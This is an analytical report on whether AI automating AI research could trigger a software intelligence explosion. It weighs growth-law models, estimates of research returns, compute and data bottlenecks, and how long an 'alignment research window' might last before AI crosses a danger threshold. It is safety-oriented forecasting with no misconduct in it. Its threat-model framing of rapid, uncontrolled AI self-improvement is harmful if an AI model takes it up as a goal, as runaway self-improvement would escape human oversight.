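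AI does much worse on tasks that require judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests of the abilities that matter for AI research, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to show.

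How much this weakness slows AI progress depends on how much judgement AI research needs. Patel thinks it needs less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training methods work, and can find out by trying many of them. On this view, a persistent and knowledgeable AI with little taste could still find many improvements. AIs have already solved famous mathematical problems without showing much ability to pose deep new questions. The analogy with mathematics is a good reason to expect a large speed-up from AIs with poor judgement, but it is weaker for expensive experiments, because a company can afford only a few large training runs and has to choose them well.

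### Whether the acceleration compounds

The estimates so far treat the speed-up as fixed, but each better model may speed up the search for the next one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes this feedback and extrapolates to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but its date is much earlier than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment.

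Cotra first works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. AI has sped up only the algorithmic part of effective compute, not the growth in training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

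Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. With compute fixed, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers must keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months they may need to work about 10 times faster.

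Anthropic's staff give a similar number. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this result as very loose evidence.

The calculation is also sensitive to the choice of index, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included all developers, algorithmic progress needs to be only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Researchers then have to work 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. That range is close to Kwa's estimate from code output and far below 10.

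The claim that progress compounds requires a further assumption about how quickly the speed-up grows as AI improves. A simple model shows what depends on it. Take a window that would last 36 months at the old pace, start at twice that pace, and let the pace double again each time AI completes a certain amount of progress, measured in years at the old pace:

| Progress needed for the pace to double again | Length of the window | Pace when the window closes |
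|---|---|---|
| It never doubles again | 18 months | 2 times the old pace |
| 4 years' worth | 14 months | 3.4 times |
| 2 years' worth | 11 months | 5.7 times |
| 1 year's worth | 8 months | 16 times |

In this model, the pace becomes infinite within a year only if it doubles with every 1.4 years' worth of progress or less. Real research would hit physical limits first, but the condition shows how strongly progress would have to compound. METR's index figures imply that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026. If its pace climbed steadily from the old rate to twice that rate over the same year, the third row is the closest match, and AI would make about 3.4 years' worth of progress in the next twelve months. Nobody can measure how much more progress superintelligence would take, so it is unclear whether that would be enough.

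The index does not show that the pace climbed steadily, however. METR compared growth rates before and after October 2025, which can show that progress sped up but not whether the pace rose once and then held constant or kept climbing. Factors other than AI also contributed to the early part of the rise, and they will not necessarily grow as models improve.

Code output is better evidence that AI's help has kept growing. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. By the square-root rule, researchers were 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 times as fast as before. More than half of the increase over these quarters came between the first and second. METR's experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 also suggests that newer models help more than older ones, at least on a task with a clear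 score.

Progress may not keep accelerating as AI helps more. By Cotra's reasoning, researchers need a growing speed-up just to keep progress at twice the old rate, because ideas get harder to find. If AI's help grows only that fast, the pace stays constant and the window lasts 18 months. Fixed experiment compute weakens the feedback loop further. Under her assumptions, making researchers four times faster only doubles the rate of algorithmic progress.

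AI could still overcome these drags by taking over whole pieces of research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how hard METR looked or which limits it considered.

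## The software feedback loop after full automation

While people still do some of the research, their speed limits how much AI can help. Full automation removes that limit. AI systems then improve AI software, and the better software produces more or better AI systems. If this loop accelerates progress while the stock of chips stays the same, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything except the hardware, including model architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a finished model.

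Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the main argument that it could. A later paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), finds that the evidence is preliminary but consistent with an explosion. Eth and Davidson also worked on that paper, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and others. The two papers share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

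### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a large workforce of AI researchers. Training a frontier AI takes far more computation than running one copy, so a developer that has just trained an AI capable of all AI research can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate this number from the amount of text that AIs generate while they work. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI generates roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

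It also assumes that expert-level AIs will cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought considers a less favourable start, in which AIs have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, at least until running costs fell.

The AI workforce then improves the software. Some improvements reduce the computation needed to run an AI, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Others reduce the computation needed for training, so the developer can train a more capable AI on the same chips. The next round of research therefore starts with more or better researchers, but fewer easy improvements remain.

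Forethought uses a toy model to show how these two effects compete. At first, the chips can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling needs 6 papers, which two AIs write in 3 months. The third needs 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Progress therefore slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

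If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second needs 3 papers and takes 1.5 months. The third needs 4.5 papers and takes a little over a month. Progress speeds up, and in the toy model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The factor must be below two for progress to speed up, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AIs writing papers.

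### The growth law

Let *A* be software quality and *E* the amount of effective research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ describes what extra labour achieves. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they make it less than twice as fast, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

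growth rate = *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

After full automation, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. If *A* measures how cheaply AIs run, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives

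growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

This ratio is also the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.6 when each doubling of quality takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes 1.5 times as many.

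*r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Forethought works through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an *r* of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. An *r* below 1 does not guarantee a long window, because even in the second case software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Effective compute from chips and software together recently grew only about ninefold a year.

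*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because software on a fixed stock of chips must eventually approach some best possible performance. Forethought sees no good reason to expect this limit to lie just above the first AIs that can automate research. Humans were just the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and those AIs will probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood. Both facts suggest a lot of room for improvement. If software did reach its limit before AI reached the danger threshold, the window would stay open until developers had more chips.

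### Estimating r from human research

The growth law also applies to human researchers, so economists can estimate *r* before full automation. When software quality grows at a steady rate, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas must exactly cancel the growth in research effort, so *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Forethought notes that the median type of computer algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while measures of the programming workforce in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of 4, which Forethought says to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

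*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the estimates that matter most for the recent debate. It measures research effort by the number of papers published in a field and combines this with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Its central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

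Forethought had started from similar estimates of *r*, including 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. It raised its best guess to between 1 and 4 because the underlying studies leave out better tools, fine-tuning, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because progress would probably be harder with a fixed stock of chips. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate across 1.

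Chan and colleagues use the estimates to calculate a timetable. Ho and Whitfill's central values, averaged over the three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives an *r* of about 1.4 and a λ − β of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.

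For the length of the first doubling, the calculation uses 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The first nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The timetable assumes that *r* does not fall and that nothing else slows research.

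The 17 months also depend on the separate values of λ and β, not just their ratio *r*, and these estimates are especially weak. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, although extra researchers usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such a value unrealistic. They say they can't reliably estimate the two exponents separately from the data, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the same ratio allows very different speeds. If *r* stays at about 1.4 and λ is 0.5, then β is about 0.36 and λ − β is only 0.14. Progress still accelerates, but growth becomes tenfold faster only after about 24 doublings instead of 8.5.

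### What the growth law implies for the window

Suppose that the window opens at full automation and that AI must improve by three orders of magnitude in effective compute to reach the danger threshold. With the chips fixed, all of this has to come from software. Let *d* stand for λ − β. The time for software to improve by a factor *F* is

time = first doubling time × (1 − *F*^(−*d*)) / (1 − 2^(−*d*))

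If *d* is zero, every doubling takes equally long, and a thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings. The table gives the results in months for steady growth, for the accelerating case from Chan and colleagues, and for a fading case where *d* is −0.2 (for example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1).

| λ − β | First order of magnitude | Second | Third | Whole window | Whole window if the first doubling takes 1 month |
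|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 18 | 28 | 44 | 90 | 20 |

These windows are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows the true gap between the thresholds. AI may also reach the useful threshold well before full automation, which would lengthen the total window. The calculation treats a thousandfold gain in software quality as equivalent to three orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is reasonable for better training methods. But if developers used the gains to run more copies of the same AI, each copy would be no closer to the danger threshold, although a very large number of copies could be dangerous in other ways.

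The last column shows what happens if the new AI workforce speeds up research immediately, which divides every figure in a row by the same factor. In the other columns, software still doubles only every 4.5 months on the day of full automation, even though millions of AI researchers have just joined. Forethought suggests a doubling time of a month or two at that point. If the first doubling takes one month, the accelerating window lasts four months, and the final order of magnitude takes less than two weeks.

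When progress accelerates, lowering the useful threshold adds far more time to the research window than raising the danger threshold. In the accelerating case of the earlier three-speed example, where the first doubling takes 4.5 months, raising the danger threshold by one order of magnitude adds only about three weeks. Even an infinitely high danger threshold would add less than six weeks, because under the growth law, software quality becomes infinite about 19 months after full automation. Lowering the useful threshold by one order of magnitude would add at least 15 months if progress before full automation was no faster than at the start of full automation.

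If progress fades, raising the danger threshold becomes much more valuable than lowering the useful one, because with a *d* of −0.2 the fourth order of magnitude would take nearly six years. The choice between these strategies thus depends partly on whether *r* is above or below 1, which the estimates leave open.

The value of *d* matters even among accelerating cases. With an *r* of 1.4 and a λ of 0.5, the window lasts about 30 months instead of 18, and software is improving 2.6 times as fast when the window closes as when it opened, compared with about 15 times as fast in the case of Chan and colleagues.

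Steady growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which is unlikely by chance. But Forethought suggests that people could keep growth steady deliberately, or by slowing AI research when progress alarms them and speeding it up when they grow impatient. It compares this to how governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Did software improve because compute grew?

The historical estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power was growing rapidly. If that growth caused part of the software progress, the estimates overstate what researchers could have achieved on fixed hardware, and the true *r* after full automation is lower. Compute may have contributed both because more chips allow more experiments and because some algorithms are useful only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture behind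 current language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels.

This effect could be very large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates this into a 2,700-fold gain from innovations whose benefit depends on scale and only about a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. At the slower rate, software would take about eight years to double in quality. If developers stopped adding chips, the scale-dependent innovations would still work, but developers could no longer gain more from them by moving to larger training runs.

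*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem, in which a better algorithm raises capability only if developers have enough training compute to use it. AI researchers might then invent far better algorithms within weeks but still have to wait for chips before the algorithms made much difference. The alignment research window would last much longer than the growth law suggests.

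The same paper offers a more worrying explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they knew more computation was coming and looked for ways to use it. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look instead for algorithms that improve performance at that scale. Forethought doubts that this would be as easy, because each increase in compute gave human researchers a new scale at which nobody had yet found the easiest improvements. AI researchers with fixed hardware would lack that advantage. Past data can hardly show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period.

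Scale also affects the starting speed. The 4.5-month doubling time in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rests on a model in which a software improvement adds the same capability at every level of training compute, but the paper acknowledges that the compute saving could be larger at some levels than at others. A different starting speed would change all the windows in proportion, whatever the value of *r*.

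### Counting researchers

The number of published papers is a crude measure of research effort. It omits unpublished work, and counting papers by field is difficult because ideas move between fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and owe a great deal to computer vision. Counting only language processing papers therefore misses some of the work behind better language models, but adding all computer vision papers would include a lot of irrelevant work.

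The direction of this error depends on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the effort the researchers counted. If it grew more slowly, total effort doubled fewer times than the counted effort did, so the true *r* is higher than the estimate, and lower if it grew faster. Ho and Whitfill think academic research on AI has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including it would raise any estimate that counts companies alone.

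They also tried such an estimate, using OpenAI's staff and computing budgets from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, total research input grew a little over threefold a year, while software efficiency grew threefold. This gives an *r* of about 0.96, compared with 1.9 from the count of papers on language models. Changing the measure of research effort moves the estimate for the most relevant field from well above the threshold to just below it. Both estimates of *r* would be lower for AI labour working with a fixed amount of experiment compute.

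The growth law may also fail at these speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, research labour could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law then implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since some experiments take time and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

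Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that much of the explosiveness comes from the choice of equation. In the usual growth law, progress that accelerates beyond exponential growth always reaches infinity at a definite date. Under other equations, or if each round of the loop has a minimum length, growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Ord concludes that data from a limited period cannot show whether growth would run to infinity. The alignment research window could be short either way, because the danger threshold is at a finite level and growth that never reaches infinity could still cross three orders of magnitude in a few months.

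### More researchers or better researchers

The equation *E* = *kA*, which converts better software into more research labour, is exact only if *A* measures how efficiently AIs run. The historical estimates of *r* mostly measure how efficiently developers can train an AI to a given level. Doubling training efficiency produces a better AI instead of twice as many AIs. Chan and colleagues assume that this improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, but call the assumption potentially questionable. If even a very large number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, greater ability is worth more than the growth law allows, and the true *r* is higher. On the other hand, Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower *r*.

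Ord says that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He considers them something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better option. In a METR note (2026), two researchers who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call the effect of greater capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

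Tadepalli tries to avoid the problem by treating capability and efficiency separately. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on the tasks AI can do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

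If only efficiency improves, AIs do their own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that people must do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AIs take over more tasks, but each task gets less of the fixed computing power. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, a fixed number of researchers faces ever harder problems and progress slows.

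The model gives each condition its own returns figure, which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When σ is low, tasks are poor substitutes and the remaining human tasks hold back research more. The human-only share then has to shrink faster to support an explosion, because each reduction raises the limit that human tasks set on research by less.

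No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that only humans can do from METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete. The length of those tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. The model includes only the part of the growth in task length that comes from software, set at 46%, because training compute would not grow in a software intelligence explosion.

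The central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

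Better data on efficiency progress would also reduce the uncertainty the most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli's central estimate gives half its weight to the falling cost of running publicly available models at a fixed level of performance, and the rest to three estimates based on training.

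The model has three important gaps. It leaves out experiment compute, and it never reaches full automation, because people always keep some tasks. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely a more efficient worker, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. It still suggests that after full automation, when no human-only tasks remain, further gains in capability in Tadepalli's sense cannot add to acceleration, which then depends on efficiency returns that are almost exactly at the threshold.

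With an *r* of 1.07, a λ of 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the three orders of magnitude in the earlier example take about 37 months, which is closer to steady growth than to the accelerating case. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency progress implies a doubling time of about nine months, which would double the window to about 74 months. But if the arrival of millions of AI researchers immediately made progress six times as fast, the window would shrink to about 12 months. The window can therefore be short even if progress barely accelerates after full automation, provided the first jump in research speed is large enough.

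## Experiments and hard-to-automate tasks as brakes

The growth law for the software loop has researchers as its only input, although they also need compute to test their ideas. If a company adds millions of AI researchers without adding chips, each one has very little compute for experiments. How much this slows progress depends on whether extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

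Economists often treat questions like this with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *K* be experiment compute and *L* research labour, each equal to 1 at the start. Research output is then

output = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. One input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but adding more of just one helps little when σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), the form used in Cotra's square-root calculation.

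Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, and labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output rises by the square root of 100, or tenfold. At 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or just under 2. If AI progress speeds up in proportion to research output, a 24-month window shrinks to 2.4 months at an elasticity of 1 and to about 12 months at 0.5.

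| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | What becomes of a 24-month window with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 2.4 months |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit | 3 weeks |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling, and only more compute raises that ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer that already has a hundred times the labour multiplies its output by a further factor of 9 when it gets ten times the experiment compute. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase in compute multiplies output by about 3.

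Automated researchers also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 0.5, a developer that gave half of its experiment compute to a new AI workforce would get slightly less research done than before the workforce arrived.

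Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the software feedback loop. They assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers and hold the stock of chips fixed. If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates when *r* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, doubling labour no longer doubles research effort, and their condition amounts to *r* exceeding 1/(1 − γ). With equal weights, *r* must exceed 2, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all lower, between 1.2 and 1.9. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

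These conditions describe the loop's long-run behavior, and the research window may close long before then. At an elasticity of 0.8, the loop cannot sustain itself, but output can still rise almost 16-fold. If ideas did not get harder to find, that increase would cut a 24-month window to about six weeks.

### What AI companies' budgets reveal

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. A company that keeps its research costs as low as possible will choose its inputs so that

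ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

If a company uses 2.5% more compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is about 2.5. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

When the input is plain computation, σ comes out at 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In this version the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

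number of experiments = *x* × research compute / compute of the frontier training run

The factor *x* represents how well researchers can learn from smaller runs. This time the estimated elasticity, σ, is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get more experiments.

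Both results come from the same decade of spending, in which compute took a growing share of research budgets and wages a shrinking one. Computation also became much cheaper relative to wages. If research depends on the total amount of computation, companies bought so much more of the cheaper input that its share of the budget rose, as they would if compute could replace researchers' labor. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If research depends on experiments of that size, companies spent a growing share of their money on an input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if their researchers could not do without it.

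The estimate of σ for frontier experiments stays close to or below zero in every check Whitfill and Wu ran. The estimate for plain computation is less stable. It is 1.49 from 2020 onwards and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, but it drops to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a σ of 0.89 rules out a lasting acceleration that a σ of 2.58 allows. The gap between 0.89 and 1 matters much less for the alignment research window, because a hundredfold rise in labour gives about seven times the output at 0.89 and ten times at 1.

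The weakest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would be affected, and the one for frontier experiments could be "badly wrong", because a constant ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

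The choice between the two versions remains open. The version that uses plain computation has better data. If it were right, though, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This favours the view that experiments have to grow with frontier runs, although 27 observations from a period when training compute kept rising can hardly settle the question. A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As an easier substitute, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

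### Learning more from each experiment

AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute by learning from smaller runs. Suppose a company has just enough research compute for one frontier training run. It can do one full-size experiment, or a thousand (*x* = 1,000) if runs a thousandth of the size give reliable answers.

To keep the loop going, however, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that *x* grew along with the workforce. A large but fixed *x* would raise the number of useful experiments once and leave the conditions for an explosion unchanged. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundred times the labour, each tenfold rise in *x* would have the same effect as a tenfold rise in chips.

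Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and think more research could plausibly improve the methods. But they also note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. The transformer, for example, gives modest gains in small models and much larger gains in big ones, so a workforce confined to small experiments might discard an idea like it.

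Another way to save compute is to choose experiments better, and AI has been improving at this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when Anthropic compared research decisions made by AI and by people, its Mythos Preview model did better than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better judgement acts like extra compute because fewer runs are wasted.

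Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of frontier-sized experiments developers can run with the same compute. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also increase the effective size of the frontier run by the same proportion. Developers would also gain little by giving up final training runs to free chips for research. If experiments already take 90% of research and development compute, adding the remaining 10% would increase the compute for experiments by only about 11%.

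AI agents can run out of ideas even where experiments are cheap. METR tested agents on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Judging by interviews with contributors, human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements for less than that, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but cannot reach the higher ones. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and a more capable model may find further improvements. Still, the result is evidence that a developer cannot always make more progress by running more copies.

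### Tasks that still need people

Human labour can become the scarce input in the same way as compute. The production function then combines research tasks, some done by AI and some by people. In Tadepalli's version, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0, research can speed up at most tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. The limit rises to 100-fold at a σ of 0.5, and to about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. A few tasks that only people can do therefore slow research severely if the rest of the work is useless without them, but only mildly if researchers can partly work around them.

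The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. On Tadepalli's central figures, each doubling of the total research effort so far cuts the share of human-only tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit about 11-fold, when a twofold rise would be enough to keep the loop going. Slow automation was the sole obstacle to an explosion in just 7% of the simulations.

This is reassuring only if task length is a good guide to what AI can do, because the model assumes that an AI with a given time horizon can do every shorter task. AI still fails at some fairly short tasks. Chan and colleagues mention debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced people solve in hours or days and that GPT-6 fails. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate, or on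 how much waiting for people to do them would slow research.

AI is also likely to help some parts of model development much more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that this will produce "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total compute needed. Other gains have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses them at 50% of their potential, it can get at most twice as good. A twofold gain is 0.3 orders of magnitude, a tenth of a window spanning three orders of magnitude.

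According to the paper, the largest spurts will probably come where results take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster, with smaller ones in designing new architectures. Such spurts would make the pace of research a poor guide to the time left. A developer who extrapolated from a spurt would expect the window to close too soon, and could be unprepared for the next spurt after extrapolating from a lull.

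AI could likewise improve quickly at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms, but more slowly at the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Whether this leaves time for alignment research depends on which skills would make AI dangerous. Success at hacking is easy to check, so AI could become dangerous at hacking even if only its narrow skills improve quickly. If the main danger is an AI that can run companies or armies, it may take much longer to arrive.

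### Running short of data

Models learn from data, and a larger workforce does not automatically provide more of it. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the internet will probably not yield new data fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and coding, developers train models on their own attempts at problems, which an automatic check marks right or wrong. This method also suits AI research, because an agent can change a training script and measure the result. It does not suit biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly laboratory work.

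In the production function, labour might be able to replace data by producing it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, offers some evidence that it can. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining than architecture did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better synthetic text. This is ordinary machine learning work, which AI could take over along with the rest of AI research.

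However, the study used public pretraining datasets and provides little evidence about the later stages of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that filtering looks like a one-time gain, while the supply of data for later training may be easier to expand and automate.

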